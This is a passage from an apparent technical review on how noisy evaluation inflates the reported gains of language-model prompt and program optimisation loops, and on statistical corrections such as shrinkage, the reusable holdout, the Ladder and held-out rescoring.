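| 1.5 billion, betting test | 1.0 | 0% | 57 points |
| 3 billion, any higher score | 3.0 | 30% | 54 points |
| 3 billion, betting test | 1.0 | 0% | 74 points |

The 20-point difference for the larger model is within the variation between runs. The betting test used about 18% fewer evaluations than the usual rule. An ordinary paired test on a fixed number of questions accepted the same single edit and gained as much, so this experiment supports statistical testing more than it supports betting specifically. When ZayxShawn made the harmful sentence milder, so that removing it would gain about 18 points, the usual rule gained all 18 and the betting test gained 14.

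In a second experiment, there was no large improvement to find, and the models' answers varied at random. The usual rule accepted 13 to 21 edits per run, compared with fewer than one for the betting test, and the smallest model lost 4.9 points of accuracy. The check found no gain in 72–100% of the edits the usual rule accepted. With only 120 questions, however, a small real gain is easy to miss.

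The 5% limit applies to each candidate separately, so up to five of every hundred useless candidates may still pass. The limit also assumes the questions are new to the candidate, but these loops used the same 40 questions throughout, so later edits can adapt to them. ZayxShawn therefore treats the low error rate over a whole run as an experimental result, not a guarantee.

### Shrinking the score or measuring again

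Accepting fewer false gains does not make the winner's logged score accurate. The correction that takes the least extra work is the shrinkage described earlier, which multiplies the winner's lead over the average candidate by the reliability. With 16 candidates each measured once, it reduces a lead of 8.8 points to 3.2. If the normal model holds and the variances are known, the designer can use the plan that finds the best candidate and still report that candidate's performance without bias.

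Measuring some candidates twice gives an estimate of the noise variance, but a single generation gives only a rough estimate of the variance of true performance. The variance of 16 scores is 25 on average, with a standard deviation of about 9. Subtracting a noise variance of 16 leaves an estimate of 9 for true performance, with the same standard deviation. The estimated reliability could easily be anywhere from 0 to about 0.5, and the corrected lead anywhere from 0 to nearly 5 points. Pooling the scores of ten similar generations reduces the standard deviation of the variance estimate to about 3.

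A fresh held-out measurement does not depend on the normal model. It is unbiased for the chosen evaluator if the held-out items are a random sample of the cases the winner will meet and the designer picks one winner before using them. The drawback is that these items cannot help the search, and the designer must accept the result, whatever it is. If the designer instead tests ten equally good finalists on the held-out items, with independent noise of 2 points, and reports the highest score, that score will be about 3 points too high on average.

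### Using held-out data more than once

Held-out items quickly lose their value if a search has access to exact scores on them. For example, someone who knows nothing about a subject could submit 100 random answer sheets for a test of 100 yes-or-no questions, keep the sheets that scored above 50%, and answer each question by majority vote among them. The combined sheet would get about 70% of these questions right but only 50% of new ones, because the scores revealed part of the answer key.

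Two methods from 2015 allow repeated use by limiting how much each answer reveals. The first is the reusable holdout of Cynthia Dwork and colleagues:

1. Compute the candidate's score on the selection set and on the held-out set.
2. If the two agree to within a threshold, blurred by a little random noise, report the score from the selection set.
3. Otherwise report the held-out score with random noise added, and count this as one use of a fixed budget.
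4. Stop when the budget runs out.

When a candidate's scores on the selection and held-out sets agree, the searcher learns almost nothing new about the held-out items, so the method can answer very many queries. Only candidates that have overfitted the selection set use up the budget. The method assumes that the items are independent draws from the same population and that the searcher has no other access to the held-out set. Its drawbacks are that it adds noise and needs a held-out set large enough to tolerate that noise.

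The second method is the Ladder, which Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt designed for machine-learning competitions:

1. Store the best held-out score reported so far.
2. Score each new candidate in private.
3. If it beats the stored score by at least a fixed step, such as 1 point, round the new score to a multiple of the step, report it and store it.
4. Otherwise report only that there was no improvement.

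With a step of 1 point, the reported score can improve at most 100 times, however many candidates a competitor submits. The random answer sheets would mostly get the reply "no improvement", so the competitor would learn little from them. The guarantee covers only the best score so far, not the score of each candidate. It is also weaker than the guarantee for a single fresh measurement, because the error bound shrinks roughly with the cube root of the number of items. Halving the bound therefore takes about eight times as many items instead of four.

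An evolutionary loop that keeps the parent's old score and accepts only gains above a margin already works much like the Ladder. However, many language-model loops also give the model a list of the questions the parent got wrong when asking it to write new candidates. If those questions come from the held-out set, the list reveals far more about the set than the score does, and the Ladder's guarantee no longer applies.

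### SIREN, a report on the whole procedure

A designer may want to know how well a search method performs in general and not just how good one winner is. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, propose a method called SIREN for reporting results after a search over prompts or programs:

1. End the search and freeze a shortlist of candidates.
2. Take a pool of test items that the search did not use, and split it at random into two halves.
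3. Score the shortlist on one half and give higher-scoring candidates more weight.
4. Average the candidates' scores on the other half, using those weights.
5. Repeat with new splits and average the results.
6. Estimate the uncertainty by randomly reweighting the test items, which does not require running the search again.

The statistical theory requires weights that change smoothly with the scores. Giving all the weight to the top scorer violates this requirement, because a tiny change in the scores can put a different candidate on top. In simulations with near-ties, the confidence intervals for this rule contained the correct value as little as 89.8% of the time, compared with 93.7–96.0% for smooth weights.

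Zhang and colleagues compared SIREN with the usual practice of reporting the highest score on the pool. They used mathematics and law questions, 11 open-weight language models, two search methods and four search budgets, with ten splits per report. Across the four combinations of subject and search method, the highest score exceeded their reference value by an average of 1.0 to 3.1 points, while SIREN's average error was at most 0.2 points. For mathematics with random search, using the highest score led to the right conclusion about whether tuning had beaten the default prompt in 21 of 44 cases, compared with 42 for SIREN.

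These figures exaggerate the overstatement, because the reference value is the long-run result of SIREN's own weighting rule, which weights each candidate by exp(score), with scores between 0 and 1. Candidates that score 30% and 40% get weights of 47.5% and 52.5%, so the reference is close to a plain average of the shortlist. The best candidate should be above that average even if the scores contain no noise. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison mixes estimation error with differences between reporting rules.

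Another of their baselines allows a rough correction. It picks the top scorer on one half of the pool, scores it on the other half, and averages over ten splits, so selection does not bias its estimate of that rule's performance. The highest score on the pool exceeded this baseline by 0.7 to 0.9 points in all four combinations. The true overstatement is probably slightly smaller, because the baseline picks its winner using only half of the items. A designer who plans to use the single best candidate would learn more from this baseline than from SIREN's default weights.

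### Correcting the top score on a leaderboard

Sometimes no fresh items are available, as when a public leaderboard has already scored every system on every task. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimate the winner's overstatement from the existing table of results:

1. Draw a random sample of m tasks from the N in the table, allowing repeats.
2. Find the system with the highest score on this sample.
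3. Subtract that system's score on the full table from its score on the sample.
4. Repeat thousands of times and average the differences.
5. Multiply the average by √(m/N) and subtract the result from the top score on the leaderboard.

The small sample stands in for the benchmark, and the full table stands in for the truth. Step 5 scales the result down because a smaller sample has more noise. With 500 tasks, Xu and colleagues drew 268 at a time. Drawing fewer than N tasks matters when several systems are equally good. The full table shows small, accidental gaps between them, and drawing N tasks would mean counting those gaps as partly real. The noise in smaller samples is large enough to obscure them.

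On SWE-bench Verified, a software engineering test with 500 tasks and 173 entries, two systems tied for first place at 79.2%. The correction lowered both to 78.3%. The top score had risen 13 times during 2025, and seven of those rises were smaller than this 0.9-point correction. Across 14 benchmarks, the correction for first place ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points, and the largest was for a benchmark with only 50 tasks.

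Xu and colleagues tested the method by splitting each benchmark's tasks in half 200 times, ranking the systems on one half and rescoring them on the other. The correction cut the average error in the winner's score across the 14 benchmarks from 2.38 points to 0.73. They also tested it on simulated leaderboards with known true scores, where it cut the average overstatement from 1.41 points to 0.21. The typical size of the error in any one winner's score fell much less, from 1.97 points to 1.55, because the correction removes the average effect of luck, and a particular winner may have been more or less lucky than average.

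The theory assumes that the tasks are independent draws, that the set of systems is fixed, and that systems are either exactly equal or clearly different. If the true differences are about as large as the noise, the correction may leave some bias or remove too much. The theory also does not cover systems adapted to earlier scores on the same tasks, as happens in every generation of an evolutionary search. A designer could still apply the correction to the final shortlist of a search, after scoring every candidate on tasks the search never used.

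## Evidence from language models that improve their own instructions

The theory of noisy selection is hard to apply to a language model that repeatedly rewrites its own instruction. The loop scores every generation on the same questions, which also helped choose the instruction each generation starts from. Hu and Tang ran several hundred such loops and compared their scores with results on questions the loops never used.

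### The experiment

The main study used two models from the open Qwen2.5 family, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. In each loop, the same model answered the questions and wrote the new instructions. One task was TREC, described earlier, which sorts questions by answer type. The others were Banking77, which sorts bank customers' messages into 77 categories, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

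Every loop began with a one-sentence instruction, such as "Answer the question," and ran for 20 generations of up to four rewrites. The selection set had 16, 64 or 256 questions and stayed the same throughout a run. Another 600 questions per task provided the held-out accuracy.

Hu and Tang first ran exploratory loops with three random seeds per configuration. They then pre-registered the main study, writing down their hypotheses and tests before the first run. It covered four settings, with eight seeds for each combination of acceptance rule and set size. In the exploratory loops, the examples of wrong answers shown to the model had come from the selection set, so a larger set gave the model more varied feedback as well as more accurate scores. To correct this, the main study drew the examples from a separate pool of 256 questions.

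### Scores rose everywhere, accuracy only on one task

These are the averages for loops that accepted any higher score, in percentage points:

| Setting | Real gain, 16 questions | Real gain, 256 questions | Score minus held-out accuracy, 16 questions | Score minus held-out accuracy, 256 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC, 1.5 billion | 13.7 | 24.2 | 17.3 | 1.4 |
| TREC, 7 billion | 14.0 | 20.4 | 16.6 | 1.3 |
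| Banking77, 1.5 billion | −0.6 | −0.5 | 13.2 | 2.7 |
| GSM8K, 1.5 billion | 1.5 | 3.1 | 19.6 | 4.9 |

The final score exceeded held-out accuracy by 13 to 20 points with 16 selection questions and by 1 to 5 points with 256. The reduction was statistically significant in three settings and narrowly missed significance on Banking77.

Using more selection questions made the score more accurate on every task but led to better instructions only on TREC. On GSM8K the difference in real gain was 1.6 points with a standard error of 2.2, and on Banking77 the loops gained nothing at any set size.

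With 16 selection questions, the loops' scores on Banking77 rose by 12.5 points while held-out accuracy fell by 0.6 points, which is too little to distinguish from no change. The main study did not reproduce the exploratory loops' 5.4-point loss in held-out accuracy on this task, which had suggested that a small selection set could make a model steadily worse.

### Most rewrites did harm

In further runs, Hu and Tang scored every rewrite on the held-out questions, including those the loop rejected. On TREC, all of the 1.5-billion-parameter model's first rewrites beat the one-sentence starting instruction, by 6.8 points on average. On Banking77 and GSM8K, none did, and they scored 11.5 and 7.7 points lower on average. This probably explains why a larger selection set helped only on TREC, since more accurate scores cannot help a search with hardly any good candidates to find.

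After the first generation, only 4 to 39% of rewrites improved on the incumbent instructions, depending on the setting, and the average effect ranged from −0.2 to −13.5 points. Using a stronger model to write the instructions made little difference. When a 14-billion-parameter model wrote them for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, 9 to 20% of the later rewrites helped. These shares are approximate because each held-out comparison has a standard error of 1.5 to 2 points, and many effects are smaller than that.

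The same runs tested the breeder's equation, used here to predict what share of the winner's lead was real. In nine settings, the predicted and observed shares differed by about 6 percentage points on average. With 16 questions, between 1% and 51% of the lead was real.

The equation describes a single choice on fresh questions, so in these loops it applies only to the first generation. For rewrites accepted in that generation, Hu and Tang also allowed for the extra bias from acceptance, using data from earlier pilot runs. With 16 questions, the measured gains were too high by 9.1 points on average, compared with a predicted 9.0, but the predictions for some individual settings were far off. On Banking77 the gains were too high by 12.9 points, compared with a predicted 7.0, and on TREC with the smaller model by 1.9 points, compared with a predicted 5.9.

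### Lock-in

Later replacements did not fit the prediction. With 16 questions, their measured gains were too high by 5.2 points on average, about half the 9.7 points the model predicts for fresh questions. Hu and Tang suggest a mechanism they call lock-in, where an incumbent that was lucky on the selection set becomes hard to replace because every rival is tested on the same questions.

Suppose the incumbent has a true performance of 70% but answered 14 of the 16 selection questions correctly. A rewrite with a true performance of 75% then needs at least 15 correct answers to replace it. If the rewrite's answers are independent of the incumbent's, this happens about 6% of the time. If the loop scored both on new questions, the rewrite would outscore the incumbent a little over half the time.

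Lock-in would also explain the smaller errors in later gains. If the old incumbent's score was 10 points too high and its successor's is 14 points too high, the measured gain is too high by only 4 points. The total error still kept growing. With 16 questions, the incumbent's score was too high by 7.6 points on average in the first three generations and by 13.6 points after the tenth, not counting the error in the starting instruction's score.

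The effect resembles the overvaluation that builds up when a program keeps a parent's old score, but here measuring the parent again on the same questions would not remove it. The effect is weaker when the rewrites are more similar to the parent. A rewrite that gives nearly the same answers also keeps the lucky ones, so the parent's luck does not put it at a disadvantage.

Hu and Tang did not isolate the cause. In the runs that scored every rewrite, which used 256 selection questions, the share of rewrites that beat the incumbent on the selection set fell from 61% in the first generation to 1.7% after the tenth. Either lock-in or a shortage of good rewrites could explain this fall. The share with a held-out gain of more than 1.8 points fell almost as fast, from 32% to 2.3%. Another 14% of the late rewrites had smaller held-out gains, and the loops accepted almost none of them. Gains that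 small are within the error of the held-out test, so the rejected rewrites may have been real improvements or useless changes.

An exploratory comparison on TREC, with 64 selection questions, tested loops that used new questions in every generation against loops that reused the same ones. Over three runs, the loops with new questions replaced the incumbent 33 times, compared with 16 times for the others, and ended with a smaller real gain, 14.4 points instead of 21.3. This agrees with the theory that an overvalued parent can protect a search when most changes are harmful. However, the loops with new questions also produced fewer usable rewrites per generation, 2.3 instead of 3.1, which could also explain the smaller gain, and three runs are too few to separate the two explanations.

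### Stricter rules did not improve whole runs

If most rewrites do harm, a loop should apparently accept fewer of them. Hu and Tang compared the usual rule, which accepts any higher score, with three stricter ones:

- A calibrated gate estimates each rewrite's true effect by shrinking its measured gain, using averages from earlier pilot runs, and accepts the best rewrite only if the estimate is positive.
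- Select-then-confirm picks the best rewrite on half of the selection set and accepts it only if it also beats the incumbent on the other half.
- McNemar's test, a standard significance test, looks only at the questions that exactly one of the two instructions answers correctly.

With 16 questions, the calibrated gate ended 2.1 points below the usual rule on average, with a 95% interval from −4.3 to 0.1. Select-then-confirm ended 1.6 points below, with a standard error of 1.2. Neither difference is statistically significant, but the gate is unlikely to offer a worthwhile benefit. The gate was clearly worse on GSM8K, where its calibration came from a single pilot run, and select-then-confirm was clearly worse on TREC with the larger model. McNemar's test fell furthest behind on TREC, by 7.4 points with the smaller model and 12.3 with the larger. It accepted only three changes in 16 runs, so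 most of those runs kept their starting sentence.

The gate had looked promising in single decisions. When Hu and Tang replayed individual generations with fresh sets of 16 questions, the usual rule lowered true performance by 0.47 points per decision, and the gate did 0.77 points better than the usual rule. The gate accepted a rewrite in 8% of decisions, compared with 44% for the usual rule, but more than half of the rewrites it accepted were harmful.

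Lock-in may account for part of the contrast. On a reused set, an incumbent with a lucky score is already hard to beat, so requiring a further margin could block the few good rewrites that remain. The early generations on TREC also matter, because nearly every rewrite there is a large improvement and each rejection wastes one. Hu and Tang did not test either explanation. ZayxShawn's betting test accepted as large an improvement as the usual rule when one edit could gain more than 50 points. Strict rules probably sacrifice less improvement when improvements are that easy to detect.

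### Scoring the start and the finish on unused questions

A loop that cannot avoid lucky choices can still report its gain accurately. Hu and Tang scored the starting instruction and the late incumbent on questions that had played no part in the search, and compared the result with the loop's own figures. In 151 runs with 16 selection questions, the real gain averaged 6.2 points, and the estimates had these errors:

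| Estimate of the gain | Average error | Typical size of error |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in the selection score | +10.8 | 15.5 |
| The same, with each step shrunk for luck | +0.7 | 10.7 |
| 32 unused questions | −0.1 | 7.7 |
| 64 unused questions | 0.0 | 5.7 |
| 128 unused questions | −0.1 | 4.4 |

Scoring two instructions on 64 questions takes 128 evaluations, a tenth of what such a loop uses on its candidates. This removes the average error, but single estimates are still off by about 6 points. Hu and Tang calculate that detecting gains of a few points would take a few hundred questions.

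Shrinkage needs no extra evaluations and corrects the overall average almost as well, but it removes too much on TREC, where the early gains are large and real, and too little on Banking77 and GSM8K. The formula compares the rewrites in one generation with each other, so it cannot detect an error that all of them share through the reused questions.

When loops selected instructions using 256 questions, the selection score was typically off by 4.7 points, compared with 6.7 points for a test on 64 held-out questions. A designer with a large selection set therefore gains little from a small held-out set, even though only the held-out estimate is unbiased.

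### Starting from an instruction that already works

A one-sentence starting instruction leaves plenty of room for improvement. Hu and Tang repeated the loops with a newer model, Qwen3.5-4B, which gained 37 to 39 points on TREC from the same starting sentence, nearly all of it in the first generation. They then restarted the loop from the final instruction of one of those runs, which is closer to what someone maintaining a working system would do.

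With 16 selection questions, scores on those questions rose by 14.8 points on TREC and 11.7 on Banking77, while held-out accuracy fell by 1.5 points on TREC and rose by 0.2 on Banking77. With 256 selection questions, the scores rose by 6.0 and 3.6 points, and held-out accuracy rose by 4.6 and 2.0. These figures are averages over eight seeds. Hu and Tang added four of the seeds after seeing the results from the other four, so they call their combined significance tests exploratory.

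### GEPA and MIPROv2

Established optimisers show the same overstatement. GEPA, introduced earlier, keeps a pool of instructions and scores them all on one validation set that it reuses throughout. Hu and Tang gave it Qwen3.5-4B to answer the questions and a 27-billion model to write the instructions. Each run could score an instruction on a question 1,000 times. The averages over five runs were:

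| Task and validation questions | Gain in validation score | Real gain |
|---|---|---|
| TREC, 16 | 38.8 | 19.2 |
| TREC, 64 | 24.4 | 19.3 |
| TREC, 256 | 15.9 | 18.9 |
| Banking77, 16 | 18.8 | 1.2 |
| Banking77, 64 | 7.5 | 2.4 |
| Banking77, 256 | 2.9 | 1.2 |

With 16 questions on TREC, the validation score put the gain at twice its real size, yet the returned instruction was as good as those chosen with 256 questions. (GEPA's developers report accuracy on separate test sets, so this is no evidence against their published gains.)

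The budget explains part of this result. A full validation pass uses 256 evaluations with the large set and only 16 with the small one. Within 1,000 evaluations, the runs with 256 questions found about three new instructions, while those with 16 questions asked the writing model for about ten times as many rewrites. The small set allowed a wider search but made it harder to recognise the best result. On TREC with 16 questions, GEPA returned an instruction that was on average 4.9 points worse than the best one Hu and Tang scored on held-out questions. With 256 questions, the difference was 0.2 points. Some of the 4.9 points must be luck in the held-out scores, because the best instruction was picked as the highest scorer of about a dozen.

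Another likely reason is that the easy gains come first. Three new instructions were enough to gain 18.9 points on TREC, so a wider search or a better choice may have had little left to add. Longer runs support this. After 2,250 evaluations, the pools held 91 instructions when the search used 16 validation questions and 9 when it used 256, but the real gains on TREC were still 18.5 and 19.0 points, respectively.

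MIPROv2 allows a cleaner comparison of validation set sizes because it writes its candidate instructions before searching among them. Hu and Tang had it write 16 candidates and gave it 24 trials, each on the full validation set of 16 or 256 questions. The candidates were almost identical for both sizes, so the smaller set did not allow a wider search. On TREC, the returned instruction gained 11.4 points with 256 questions and 5.8 with 16. The larger set gave the better result in all five runs, but it also used sixteen times as many evaluations. On Banking77 with 16 questions, the validation score rose by 5.0 points while true performance fell by 1.6.

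More validation questions therefore improved the choice among a fixed set of candidates on TREC. With GEPA, the total budget was fixed, so measuring candidates more accurately left less of it for search, and the gain and loss roughly cancelled out.

The normal model underestimated GEPA's overstatement. Where the overstatement was large, it was 1.1 to 1.9 times the predicted size. A likely cause is that GEPA uses validation scores to choose which instructions to develop further, so luck affects which instructions are in the pool before the final choice.

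### Apparent gains in a model that never changed

Noise can look like learning even without selection among candidates. In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) studied self-training, in which a model learns from its own answers by adjusting its parameters instead of its instruction. As a control, they ran the same tests on an untrained copy of Qwen3-8B.

The unchanged model first answered 200 mathematics problems twice, giving one answer to each problem per attempt. On the second attempt, it seemed to have learned 6 problems and forgotten 9. The model chose its most probable answer each time, but a server that processes many requests together can produce slightly different results from one batch to the next. In a separate test, sending the requests one at a time cut changed verdicts from 16 to 4. A comparison based on 128 answers per problem found only one change in the original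 test.

A common measure of new ability counts the problems that a model never solved before training and solves at least once afterwards. With no training between rounds, the model failed 25 competition problems in all 128 attempts, then solved 7 of them in a second round, each exactly once. The measure selects problems that the model failed the first time, and some of those failures were bad luck, so a second round will tend to look better.

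Requiring two successes removed all seven false gains. But when Xu and colleagues compared eleven evaluations of the unchanged model in pairs, 5.8% of the unsolved problems still passed this stricter test. They recommend combining all the evaluations of the unchanged model into one baseline and testing each problem against it. When they held out one evaluation to check this method, they found no false gains. With the same method, they found real gains on 33 to 37 of 60 problems across three runs in which the model learned from a stronger one. When the model trained on its own majority answers, they found gains on 19 problems in one run and 4 in each of the others.

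Noise can also spread from one task to the next. Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, tested web-browsing agents that write notes after each task and consult them later. A chance success or failure early on affects the notes and therefore all later tasks, even though the agents never choose among competing versions of themselves. In 17 of 24 comparisons, results varied more between runs when the agents used notes. On one group of 180 tasks, the gap between the best and worst of three runs was 4.4 points without notes and 7.8 points with them. A standard deviation from three runs is a rough estimate, so the overall pattern is more reliable than any single comparison.

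Task order mattered more than the average benefit. One note-taking method raised the success rate by 1.5 points when the tasks came in their usual order, which mostly runs from easy to hard, but this gain was not statistically significant. When Ye and colleagues shuffled the tasks, the same method lowered the success rate by 4.5 points. Shuffling probably does more than add noise, because the notes also contained systematic mistakes, such as advice to use programming interfaces the agents could not access.

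### Agents that rewrite their tools and programs

A harness is the software around a language model that supplies its instructions, tools and memory. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) asked whether evolving a harness achieves more than spending the same effort on repeated attempts. They gave each method five rounds on 89 tasks that an agent solves by typing commands into a computer.

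When the methods could use each task's own tests, five independent attempts with the original harness solved 82.0% of the tasks on average, because the tests identified any attempt that worked. A single attempt solved 67.6% with the original harness and 69.7% with an evolved one. With several attempts, the evolved harness solved 79.0%, still less than the original harness did with five.

Wang and colleagues then evolved harnesses on 45 tasks, chose the best on 10 others, and tested it on the remaining 34. The average gain across three models was 0.0 points. With so few test tasks, this result does not rule out a gain of a few points, and a choice based on 10 tasks is very noisy. The result is still clear evidence against the large gains that a designer might infer from the tasks used in the search.

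The result was different in long computer games, where the agent revised its harness while playing and the comparison method used the same budget to refine its play with a fixed harness. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of games with unexplained rules, revising the harness raised one model's average score from 43.3 to 77.5 and another's from 21.1 to 38.2. Each revised harness only had to work for the game at hand, and the best score reached during play was what counted. The search therefore did not need to estimate how the harness would perform elsewhere.

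*MLE-bench* (2024) tests agents on past machine-learning competitions from Kaggle, where competitors see a public ranking during the contest but a private ranking decides the medals. The benchmark uses the private ranking because some entries overfit the public one. Agents do not see the private ranking, so they have to choose their final entry by a validation score.

*AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier experiment in which choosing the final entry by its test score would have raised the share of medals by 9 to 13 percentage points. This is an upper limit on what better selection could achieve, because choosing by test score also picks entries that were lucky on the test, which no method could do without access to the test.

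Earlier systems validated candidates on different random splits of the data, so a weak program could survive because its split was easy. Programming errors could also inflate a score. AIRA2 splits the data once and scores every program on the same hidden examples, so all candidates share part of the error. It uses another hidden set to choose the final entry. Its average position rose from the 81.5th percentile after 24 hours to the 83.1st after 72, whereas earlier systems had stopped improving or declined in long searches. Hambardzumyan and colleagues conclude that noisy evaluation, not memorised data, had caused the decline that others called overfitting.

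### How often researchers check

Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, examined 90 studies whose authors describe their systems as recursively self-improving. In 60% of the studies, the researchers reported results on tasks not used for selection. In 22%, they ran the whole loop at least twice and checked the outcomes on separate tasks. A language model did most of the classification and made many mistakes. In a random sample that people classified, the figures were 45% and 14%.

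Chen and colleagues also show why a large number of accepted changes is weak evidence of progress. If 99 proposals are all exactly as good as the original and their errors are independent, a loop that tests them one by one will accept 4.2 of them on average. Under the same assumptions, a loop like Hu and Tang's, in which the best of four useless rewrites competes in each of 20 generations, would accept about 3.3. Their real loops with 16 questions accepted between 1.5 and 2.8 changes per run, depending on the setting. Ties and shared errors lower the number, so the comparison is loose, but nobody could tell from the number of accepted changes that the TREC loops had improved and the Banking77 loops had not.

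### Programs with exact scores

AlphaEvolve's searches for mathematical constructions avoid this problem because their scores are exact and the construction itself is what the mathematician wants. As long as the checker has no loopholes, testing another candidate can never cause the search to replace its best construction with a worse one.

Exact arithmetic does not by itself prevent overfitting. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) collected 121 runs of four program-evolving systems on mathematical constructions and programming-contest problems. A contest program receives a score on public test cases, but the contest judges it on private ones. When Pelleriti and colleagues scored each new best contest program on the private cases, they found that two of the four systems had overfitted on at least 30% of their problems. On one problem, one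 system's private result improved by 1,606 rating points over the search, while another's fell by 1,610 even though its public score had risen.

Whether a score is exact depends on what the designer wants from the winning candidate. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?*, ran one evolutionary loop on several kinds of task. In one, a candidate is a route through 60 cities with known distances, and its score depends only on its length, which the program calculates exactly. In another, a candidate is a rule for packing items into bins. The program can count the bins exactly, but if the designer wants to use the rule on new items, the score is only an estimate, based on 20 sequences of items in one version and 5 in the other. In a third, a candidate is an instruction for summarising conversations, scored on a quarter of the available data.

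Zhang and colleagues measured success on every task by the best score at the end of the search. That score is the true quality of a route, but for an instruction it also includes luck, because selecting on noisy scores favours those that are too high by chance. Some of the differences they found between language models on the instruction task may therefore come from noise.
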